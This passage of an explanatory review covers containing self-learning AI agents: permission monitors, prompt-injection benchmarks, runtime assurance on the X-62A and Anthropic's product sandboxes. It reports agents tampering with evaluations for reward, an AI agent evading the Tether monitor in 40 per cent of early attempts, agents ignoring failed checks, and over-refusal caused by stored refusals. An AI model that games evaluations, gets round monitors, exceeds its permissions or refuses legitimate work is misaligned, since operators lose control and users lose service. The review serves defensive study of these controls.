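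where Vₛ is the highest reward available to an agent that breaks a rule and V꜀ the highest available to one that obeys. The model trained this way finished the job without a breach in 91.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 72.9 per cent before training and 25.0 per cent after training on output alone. It still used extra calls when the instructions allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

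Some of this restraint carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On 32 new tasks whose requirements changed halfway through, the penalized model finished safely in 89.1 per cent of attempts and the unpenalized one in 53.1 per cent. The experiment covered only one small model, and Shen leaves open whether larger models would behave the same way.

### Attempts at repair

Restoring lost restraint has proved harder than preserving it. Shen applied the penalty to a model that had already learned to break the rules, and the penalty removed only some of the violations. Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained Absolute-Zero model a round of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the model's original level.

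The researchers added a line to the prompt for the coding agent with a memory, telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. For the new workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety when choosing among answers.

| Change | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
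| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack success | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The reminders recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals in each case. Like any written instruction, they depend on the restraint they are supposed to restore.

The effects of such reminders varied widely among the newer models. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100 per cent to zero but left them at 100 per cent in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the reminder. A warning about outside code cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of malicious programs from 86 to 3 per cent, but Doubao Seed 1.8 still accepted 83 per cent.

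Letting agents correct their memory can reduce unsafe behaviour more than safety instructions do. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting their notes and encouraged them to look up outside information when unsure. With misleading notes, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 76.9 per cent of questions in the third round. Safety instructions reduced this to 45.4 per cent, and the correction tool to 16.7 per cent. But on tasks with tools, the correction tool reduced unsafe behaviour only from 83.1 to 70.0 per cent, and biased ratings raised it again to 81.7 per cent. The misleading notes for those tasks recorded whole procedures that had appeared to work, and mistakes in a procedure may be harder to spot than a false statement about medicine.

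A memory can also hold examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to an agent's experience and found that records of refusals limited the rise in attack success. The agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. *Membrane* (2026) proposes reducing this problem by storing each harmful pattern beside a similar harmless request, so the system can learn the difference.

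Most tests of repairs end soon after the repair is made. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. They also point out that a single success proves an attack works, but proving a repair works requires checking every place where the bad influence might return. For example, the shop could delete the note "Refunds please customers" and still have a script that offers a refund, written while the agent relied on that note.

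Shen's penalty requires a program that can detect each breach. When the rule limits calls to an outside service, the same program could block any call over the limit, and further training could not weaken that block. Shen left the extra calls possible so that the model could learn from breaking the rule. A company has no such reason to allow them, and could train the agent with the penalty while enforcing the rule with a coded limit. When no program can recognize the breach, as with a baseless 40-dollar refund, neither the penalty nor the coded limit is available in this form.

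## Tests of permission systems for language model agents

A permission system is software between a language model and its tools that decides whether to allow each tool call. Researchers test these systems by running agents on sets of tasks or by replaying recorded runs. They measure how many forbidden actions the system allows and how much useful work it prevents.

### How a permission system decides on a tool call

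*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes the decision as a cycle. The monitor keeps a record s of everything the rules depend on, such as which files the agent has read. Each cycle begins when the agent proposes a tool call t and has four steps.

1. The monitor intercepts the call and pauses the agent.
2. It works out the record that the call would produce, s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ describes what each tool does.
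3. It checks s′ against the rules.
4. If s′ complies, the tool runs and s′ becomes the new record. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, keeps s, and tells the agent why.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to read a private contract and email a summary to a supplier outside the company. A rule forbids the agent from emailing any outside address once it has read private material. At first, the record shows that the agent has read only public material. Opening the contract would change this to "private", which no rule forbids, so the monitor allows it. When the agent then tries to email the summary, the monitor blocks the call because the new record would show an outside email after private reading. The agent receives the reason and can offer to send the summary to a colleague inside the company instead.

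As with the shop's confidential-file rule, separate permissions for reading and sending would not be enough. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent with both permissions can leak data, and that ordinary access control cannot distinguish a leak from harmless use.

Some systems, such as the one described in *Agentao* (2026), can allow a call, deny it or ask a person to confirm it. That system can apply its strictest prohibitions before its ordinary rules, so that a broad permission cannot override them.

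Many tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Some runs include a prompt injection, which is text from an attacker telling the agent to do something the user did not ask for. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* explains the scores. Clean utility is the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes despite one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeds.

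These scores show whether the stated rules hold on the given tasks and how much less useful they make the agent. They don't measure learning, because the agent carries nothing over from one task to the next.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. In the email example, a planner turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads the contract. The program opens the contract, summarizes it, and sends the summary to the supplier. A sentence hidden in the contract might distort the summary, but it could not add another step.

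The interpreter that runs the program also records where each value came from and who may receive it. The summary inherits the contract's restrictions, so a rule can block the email at the third step. The simpler monitor described above would block every outside email after the agent had read the contract, while CaMeL could still allow an email that used only a public price list.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. The protection therefore reduces the number of tasks completed by about one-twelfth.

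That loss of usefulness may not be the same with other models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its rule checks. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful. With them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model, so separating the plan from the data was not enough to stop them. The separation also gives little protection when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, because the file's contents are supposed to determine the actions.

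In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Garby and others describe two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. A value can keep its "trusted" label even when untrusted data determined it, which resembles the leak through the shop agent's choice of greeting. CaMeL also retries after a failure, so if private data determine whether a step fails, the retries can reveal something about the data.

CaMeL is hard to move to a new setting because it needs its own interpreter and rules written for each set of tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one benchmark because the test software could not support it without replacing the core of the defence.

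*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which was about as useful as CaMeL on AgentDojo without dividing the agent into a planner and an executor. TACIT blocked every attack except one, which counted as successful because of a weakness in the scoring. A user asked the agent to book hotel A, whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation of hotel B. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the mention of hotel B as a successful attack. CaMeL's original evaluation had the same problem, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*, so a difference of one or two attacks between such systems means little.

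### Working out what a command does

CaMeL works only if each tool's effects are known in advance. But a coding agent can run almost any command, including a script it has just written, and the command's name may give no clue to its effects.

*Tether* runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It monitors system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or use the network. A proxy holds any outgoing network request. *Tether* infers simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" from these events and checks them against its rules. It then either makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests, or discards both.

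In the paper's example, an agent may upload status reports to an outside site but must not send the company's inventory there.

| Step | Report's label before the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report "sensitive" |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check of the command alone would have to treat them the same way. The label also stays with the data through any number of intermediate files.

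*Tether* cannot track exactly what a program does with the data it reads, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the system treats data as having moved between them. This avoids missing a transfer but causes false alarms, for example when an agent searches every file on the machine, including secret ones.

The researchers wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties for sequences of allowed actions of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's working memory if none is there at the start. The proofs assume that *Tether* has inferred the actions correctly. To test that assumption, the researchers asked another AI agent to get round the monitor. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at first. Each success exposed a specific bug that the researchers could fix, so by the third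 version of the monitor no attempt succeeded.

A later test replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks to compare *Tether* with Auto Mode, a language-model-based monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| *Tether* | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
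| Auto Mode with *Tether*'s rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

*Tether*'s false alarm rate was 2.3 per cent on one benchmark and 5.0 per cent on the other. In 57 of the 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside site without being asked, actions an owner might well want to block. On the larger benchmark, Auto Mode with the same rules caught 143 of 145 harmful runs and blocked 1.7 per cent of harmless ones. A language model can therefore come close to *Tether* on some tasks and interrupt less, although Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

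The perfect score covers only runs in which *Tether* could model every action. The researchers count 28.2 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in the other as requiring a judgement about content. For example, an agent might make a harmful change to code in a file it has permission to edit, and no rule about the movement of data would catch this. Many other runs involve databases or background programs, which *Tether* can detect but not follow in detail, so it has to block them or ask the user.

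The researchers also refined their rules on runs from the benchmarks, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks. Because they replayed recordings, the agent could not respond to a block, so they could not measure how often it would have found an acceptable way to finish.

When harmful runs are rare, most of the runs a monitor stops can be harmless, even if its false alarm rate is low. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with *Tether*'s overall rates would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones.

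The main advantage of this design for an agent that learns is that a newly written tool still has to go through the operating system to open files or reach the network. The labels could also follow card details that the shop's agent saves in a note, if the monitor kept its labels as long as the agent kept its notes. The replayed runs did not test this.

### Rules about the order of steps

Other rules govern the order of steps. In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of software that finds moving objects in video from a car. One step estimates how the camera moved, and the next uses that estimate to tell moving objects from the background. A rule requires the agent to validate each estimate before using it. In one recorded run, the agent validated only the final output, so a bad estimate could have led the car's planner to treat a pedestrian as background.

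Each call in that run was acceptable by itself, so VIGIL catches the mistake by keeping a record of the whole run. When a step tries to use estimate M, VIGIL searches the record for an earlier validation of M and blocks the step if there is none. It translates the rule and the record into logical formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether they contradict each other.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs, 72 of which broke a rule.

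| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec and Progent, two earlier systems, check each call separately. Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into a narrow set of permissions, which it enforces in code. Its 47 false alarms are surprising given its results on AgentDojo. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent cut attack success there from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while clean utility fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. Utility under attack rose from 54.0 to 61.3 per cent, probably because fewer attacks derailed the agent's work. Li and colleagues explain that their tasks can be done with many commands, and a narrow list leaves out some of the safe ones. The loss of usefulness therefore depends on the tasks as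 much as on the permission system.

VIGIL's own errors have two main causes. It misses actions inside a script because it records only the call that starts the script. *Tether*'s tracing could reveal some of these actions. It also raises false alarms when the language model that translates written instructions into formal rules makes a mistake. One set of instructions restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translated rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

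VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds for the translation and 0.27 for the check. A company could translate its rules once, have somebody review the translation, and reuse it, which would save time and catch some of the mistakes.

Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and confirmed violations in 34 of the runs. In one case, the instructions told the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date. The agent's version check did not confirm that the program was recent enough, but the agent continued. The written instruction failed to stop the agent even though there was no attack, and a coded check could have stopped the next command.

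### Decisions based on uncertain judgements

The rule about private documents relies on the monitor correctly identifying them. In practice, a classifier may estimate the probability that a document is private, and a redaction tool may miss some private details. The usual solution is a cut-off for each estimate, but this can hide a risk that builds up across several documents.

In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent wants to send material based on two messages to an outside service. The classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message is confidential and 0.25 that the second one is. With a cut-off of 0.5 for each message, both pass. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is

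1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59

It is risky to assume that failures are independent. If a redaction tool misses a detail 10 per cent of the time, running it twice does not necessarily cut the risk to 1 per cent, because it may miss the same detail both times. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the highest risk consistent with the individual probabilities, however the events are related.

Suppose the agent redacts file A, combines it with file B, and tries to email the result. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. Private data from A can remain only if A is sensitive and redaction fails, so the chance of this is at most 0.1. In the worst case, this never coincides with B being sensitive, and the two risks add up:

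0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30

If the events were independent, the risk would be

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

A company that blocked emails with a risk of 30 per cent or more would block this one under the first calculation and send it under the second.

An exact calculation must cover every combination of facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They prove that the result is never below the true worst case, so the approximation's errors can cause unnecessary blocks but not missed risks.

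The tests used runs from two benchmarks, one of shell commands and one of agents with tools, and left out larger cases whose exact risk could not be calculated. With thresholds of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, the method blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was over the threshold, and at least 98 per cent of the runs it blocked were over it. A method that assumed independence missed 30 to 40 per cent of the risky shell runs. The new method took an average of 221 milliseconds on the shell runs, 303 on the tool runs and 1,927 on a set of more complicated programs.

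The researchers generated the probabilities for the agent runs at random, so the results show that the approximation is accurate, not that it prevented real leaks. The bound also becomes less useful as an agent combines more files. With 20 files that each have a 5 per cent chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the monitor has to block the email at any threshold.

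Like Ray's certificate, the method depends on error rates that can become outdated as the agent learns. If the agent starts using new sources on which the redaction tool fails more often, the calculated risk will be too low.

### Permission rules that are themselves learned

In the systems so far, the rules stay the same while the agent works, though a language model may have drafted them. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, let experience change the permissions. They note that OpenClaw gives an agent at least 15 tools for every job, although summarizing a document may take only one. Their system, AgentWarden, learns from logs of past sessions which tools to offer for each of six types of task. It chooses them to maximize

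R = U − 0.3C − 5P

where U is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, C is the share of the offered tools that it did not use, and P is the number of calls that a separate checker blocked. The checker combines fixed rules with a small language model.

In a test on 100 tasks, hand-written rules cut the average number of available tools from 13.0 to 5.8, and the learned version cut it to 4.5, so most of the reduction did not depend on learning. In a larger test, the system's fixed rules, rather than its learned part, blocked all 70 attempts to run commands and all 8 attempts to start further agents.

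AgentWarden had little effect on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate fell from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent and clean utility from 90.7 to 89.7 per cent. Sidik and Rokach explain that AgentWarden controls which tools the agent calls, but these attacks arrive through what the agent reads. An attack can therefore still make an agent misuse email if the agent needs email for its task.

Learned permissions can fit each job more closely than a general list, but unlike coded limits, they are not independent of the agent's learning. AgentWarden's permissions can change when the agent's behaviour does, as can a shield recomputed from the agent's own activity, so each new version needs its own test.

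Such a limit could drift because of how R is calculated. Apart from the penalty for unused tools, the formula subtracts points only for calls that the checker blocks. A baseless 40-dollar refund passes the checker and completes the task, so it scores as high as a justified one. If the refund agent learned to grant more baseless refunds like this, nothing in the logs would lead AgentWarden to remove the refund tool.

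A designer can limit this danger by letting the learned part choose only from what a fixed rule already permits. A mistake by the learned part may then leave the agent unable to finish its work, but it cannot give the agent authority beyond what the rule permits. AgentWarden, for example, never offers tools that start other agents, whatever the learned part chooses.

### A fixed limit around an agent that learns

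Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, build a system on that principle. The operator writes down the agent's task, its prohibitions and the most authority it may have. The system computes a digest of this record, a short code that changes if the record does. Anyone can recompute the digest each time the agent starts. The agent may change its weights, memory, skills and tools without limit. It may also adopt stricter rules, but any increase in its authority requires the operator's signature.

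A gate examines the effect of each proposed action, not its name. It also has to consider what actions do in combination, because reading a secret and using the network may each be acceptable when sending the secret is not. Qin and colleagues prove that

P(an action exceeds the agent's authority) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃

where δ₁ is the chance that the gate misjudges an effect at some point in the run, δ₂ the chance that something bypasses the gate or its code fails, and δ₃ the chance that somebody substitutes a different record with the same digest. The proof assumes that the agent's learned parts cannot write to the record or the gate. Under that assumption, even a completely mistaken lesson can change only what the agent proposes.

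In tests where tampering with the evaluation could earn a reward, agents without the gate tried to do it, and on the hardest task they tried in every run. With the gate, no forbidden action took effect. Agents that received a history of earlier refusals also proposed fewer forbidden actions, including kinds whose names they had not seen before. The researchers' controls suggest that the agents had learned to avoid such effects in general rather than worked out the exact rule.

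The guarantee depends on how accurately the gate judges the effects of actions. In 32 attempts to mislead the gate, a version that looked for forbidden names and stated intentions wrongly allowed 75 per cent, while the strongest version, which checked each effect during execution, allowed none. Even if those attempts were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of building a reliable checker for arbitrary commands and scripts.

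Learning could make that problem worse. If the agent receives more reward when a forbidden action gets past the gate, further learning will favour the kinds of action that the gate wrongly allows, and an error rate measured before release will understate the rate afterwards.

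## Trials of learned controllers with a conventional backup

A gate for arbitrary computer commands has to account for effects that nobody can list in advance. Cars and aircraft are easier to supervise, because control engineers can use the laws of motion to predict roughly where the machine could be a moment from now. In a method called runtime assurance, they use these predictions to supervise controllers that they cannot verify. They keep a simpler controller ready and switch to it while it can still bring the machine to safety.

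Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The complicated controller normally operates the machine. A monitor checks where its next command would lead, and a switch chooses which controller's command reaches the machine. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in this form:

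command sent = the learner's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's command

A state counts as safe here only if it is recoverable, meaning that the backup can keep the machine within its limits from there. A shield has to work out the safe actions for every state in its model, whereas Simplex needs only one manoeuvre that works. According to the survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the main controller may be a neural network, other complex software or a human pilot. The backup also has to be a different and simpler design. A second copy of the learner could fail for the same reason as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes this weakness of ordinary redundancy.

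### When the switch has to act

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a parked lorry at 20 metres a second, and the backup simply brakes in a straight line. On a dry road, braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so the car stops in

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. A car that holds its speed covers 2 metres between checks, so the switch must act once the car is within 42 metres. If the car is 43 metres away at one check, the learner keeps control. At the next check the car is 41 metres away, and the backup stops it with a metre to spare. If the switch acted only within 40 metres, the car could be 41 metres away at one check and 39 at the next, too late to stop.

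The learner might also accelerate between checks. If the car can gain 3 metres per second every second, it could be travelling at 20.3 metres per second by the next check and need 41.2 metres to stop. The switch would then have to act at just over 43 metres. The designer has to allow for the worst command the learner could give, however rare, and the result then holds for any learner.

On a wet road, braking might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. The car now needs 80 metres to stop, or 82 with the delay, but the switch still waits until 42. If the backup starts braking with 40 metres left, the car hits the lorry at

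√(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40) ≈ 14 metres a second

The backup fails because its environment model still describes a dry road, not because the learner has changed. The designer could set the switch to 82 metres in all weather, but on dry days the backup would then take over much earlier than necessary. A sensor that measures grip would avoid this, but it would make the limit depend on the sensor.

Further learning can turn such a hidden mistake into an accident. Suppose the learner at first brakes gently from 100 metres, which works even in the rain. The switch never acts, so nobody discovers that its setting is wrong for wet roads. The learner then starts to brake at 45 metres because late braking saves time. On a dry road it can still stop the car without the backup, but the first time it brakes this late in the rain, neither controller can stop the car in time.

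### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test AI agents in dogfights under its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had taught themselves in billions of simulations. The simulations initially had no rule against overloading the airframe, but the developers added one before the live dogfights.

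The aircraft also has limits outside the agents. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers upgraded the computers in 2022 to run learned models but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. The final backup is therefore a person, which an uncrewed aircraft would not have.

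The first flights with learned agents took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights, shared between DARPA's programme and an Air Force project on longer-range combat. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights in DARPA's programme. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month of the first dogfights against a crewed F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights, so the total may be higher.

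In the dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to. Kohler's statement covers only the pilots' switch, so it does not show how often the automatic trips activated.

The Air Force describes a team that flew an agent, updated it with the flight data, and flew the new version within hours. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, describes software changes uploaded while the aircraft waited to take off, and pilots who switched between versions of an agent in the air. These accounts do not mention an agent retraining itself in flight, though they do not expressly rule it out. The flights therefore tested only a slow form of learning after deployment, in which engineers produced each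 new version.

One such change concerned an agent that closed in too fast for a gunshot. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's own account, reports that pilots suggested a rule tying closing speed to distance, that engineers built it into the training, and that later flights were safer and more precise. This restraint was trained into the agent, unlike the safety trips, which are coded limits.

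Later programmes have kept the same pattern. In Have Remy, a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles in more than 100 live test points, according to Army Recognition. The Aviationist (2026) quotes the company as saying it tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. In April 2026 another agent steered the X-62A towards a live target using data from an infrared sensor, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that a parallel programme tested extra safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits, but gives no figures for how well they worked. DARPA (2026) has since moved to ordinary F-16s with a conversion kit that lets a pilot flip a switch to choose between human and AI control.

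### A filter that a pilot tried to break

A more detailed record comes from a different safety system on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends the two controllers instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ depends on a safety margin h. To find the margin, Guardrails simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present position and calculates how close the turn would come to a limit. It then sets

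λ = e^(−βh)

where a higher β makes it step in later. With a large margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. With no margin left, λ is 1 and the backup flies the aircraft. Suppose the pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees a second, and the backup calls for 10 degrees a second the other way. When λ is 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 15 degrees a second. When λ is 0.9, it rolls away at 5.

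A human pilot flew these tests and tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace, even while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll into that airspace. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down because control kept passing back and forth.

Guardrails never commanded more than the 4 g limit, but the measured force briefly exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. This is a milder version of the wet-road problem. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a more detailed model or adding a safety margin below the limit.

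They count all 14 test points as successes. Even if the 14 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 19 per cent. Singletary also runs a company that develops such safety systems.

For Guardrails, a pilot who wants to cross a boundary can stand in for a badly trained agent, because the formula treats their commands the same way. Such a pilot is probably a harder test than an agent that mostly stays clear of the limits. But a learning agent could try commands that no pilot would think of, over far more than five flights.

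### Machines that learn while they run

Some systems learn while operating. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes NASA flights in which a test aircraft modelled its own behaviour in the air and used the model to control itself, while a remote pilot could take over at any time. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a system that adjusted the X-62A's flight controls in the air. The company plans online learning for the next version. Both systems adapt how an aircraft responds to its controls, not what it tries to do.

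*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) applied Sha's architecture to a four-legged robot that learned while it walked. The learner controls the robot only in an inner region, within a set fraction of every safety limit. If the robot's body may rise or sink by 10 centimetres and the fraction is 0.8, the backup takes over at 8 centimetres. The remaining 2 centimetres allow for delays, like the extra 2 metres in the braking example. The learner resumes control when the robot returns to the inner region.

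The learner also trains on records of the backup's actions, and it uses more of them when the robot is close to a limit. To test the learner, the researchers switched the backup off in the first and twentieth episodes. They report that the learner was safe without it by the twentieth, after a total of 300 seconds of walking. The agents that learned *Snake* behind a shield remained more dependent on the shield, perhaps because they had no examples of rescues to learn from. One episode without the backup is weak evidence that the robot would stay safe.

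The backup in this design updates its physical model with the latest sensor readings whenever it takes over. Mao and colleagues tested this design in a simulation with uneven ground and ice. A robot with an earlier form of runtime assurance fell, and one with an earlier Simplex design hit an obstacle. The new backup alone completed the route in 55.5 seconds, and the learner and backup together took 45.3 seconds. The guarantee still requires the model's error to stay below a known bound, so the system estimates the error as it runs and tries to correct for it.

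Cars have learned to drive on real roads with a person as the backup. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a car started with almost random behaviour, and its human supervisor took over frequently during the first 10,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, it could complete the route without help. Early in training, however, its safety depended on how fast the supervisor reacted.

### Reading intervention counts

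A trial with no switches to the backup is hard to interpret, because the agent may have behaved well or the test may never have brought it near a limit. In a driving benchmark in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), neither of the two conditions for switching to the backup occurred. The supervisor affected the results only by restricting steering and throttle during normal driving, so the experiment tested those restrictions but not the switch.

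A high count does not prove that the backup works either. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports figures from training logs on three benchmark tasks in which a recovery controller was the backup.

| Task | Steps under the backup | Average length of a rescue | Failed rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.8% | 4.9 steps | 0.21% |
| Ant | 27.6% | 159 steps | 8.72% |
| Go1 | 12.9% | about 20 steps | at most 2.96% |

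At these rates, HalfCheetah would need about 15,900 rescues in a million steps and have 33 failures. Ant would need only about 1,700 rescues, but about 150 of them would fail. Ant would therefore look safer in a report that counted only rescues.

Logs like these can cover millions of steps, but any mistake in the simulator carries over into them. Real trials can reveal such mistakes. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager says the first flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. A policy from an earlier method did not stay safe on Mao and colleagues' real robot, although its training in simulation had varied the delays and friction to prepare it for reality.

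The real trials are very short, however. Trimble, in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A*, gives a 17-hour period for DARPA's flights in December 2022. DARPA describes several days of flying, so the figure probably means hours in the air. If a system runs for 17 hours without a failure, and failures occur at a constant rate, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about

3 / 17 ≈ 0.18 failures an hour

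or one every six hours. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would need about 30,000 hours without one.

Strictly speaking, each update to a learned pilot restarts the count of flight hours. The X-62A's safety trips have kept the same core design since the late 1990s, so evidence about them can build up while the agents change. Hours flown with earlier controllers are less informative if a new agent flies in ways they never did, because it may then need rescuing from situations in which the trips have never been tested.

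## What deployed sandboxes and permission prompts have shown

Software agents work on customers' computers every day, whereas test aircraft fly for a few hours at a time, and this longer use exposes failures that a trial can miss. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains how the company confines three products built on its Claude models and where those limits failed. The figures are the company's own, and because it has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safe, its admissions of failure are more persuasive than its reports of success.

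According to Anthropic, an agent's risk depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but wider access has increased the damage they could do. If training halves the chance of a failure but new permissions make a failure ten times as damaging, the expected damage is five times as high. The company therefore puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent can reach.

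### Three products and what they leave within reach

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session, and outside services the user has connected |
| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the programmer's own computer | Files for reading, the project folder for writing, and whatever else the programmer approves |
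| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has chosen, allowed network destinations and connected tools |

A container separates a program from the rest of the machine it runs on. A virtual machine separates the program more fully by imitating a whole computer with its own operating system.

The claude.ai container lasts for one session, so the agent cannot leave a script there for its next job. It therefore has no lasting place to work, which makes it less useful. A mistake inside the container cannot damage the user's computer. The main danger is to Anthropic's own systems and to other customers' data.

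Claude Code has to work on the programmer's files. At first it read files freely and asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox, which lets the agent write inside the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default. A process outside the sandbox can still run a command without these restrictions, so a user who carelessly approves a command can lift them.

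Cowork depends less on user approval because office workers cannot be expected to judge computer commands. Passwords and access keys stay outside its virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and left the code it executes inside. It also moved some tools out, partly because they had to work with other programs on the computer. The company says moving the main loop had little effect on security. Both changes still show how a developer can loosen a strict design for practical reasons.

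If an accountant gives Cowork access to a folder of invoices, a mistake by the agent could damage all of them, but not the payroll records in another folder. Cowork can also treat a folder as read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. Blocking deletions would not stop the agent from writing wrong figures into the invoices.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate measures

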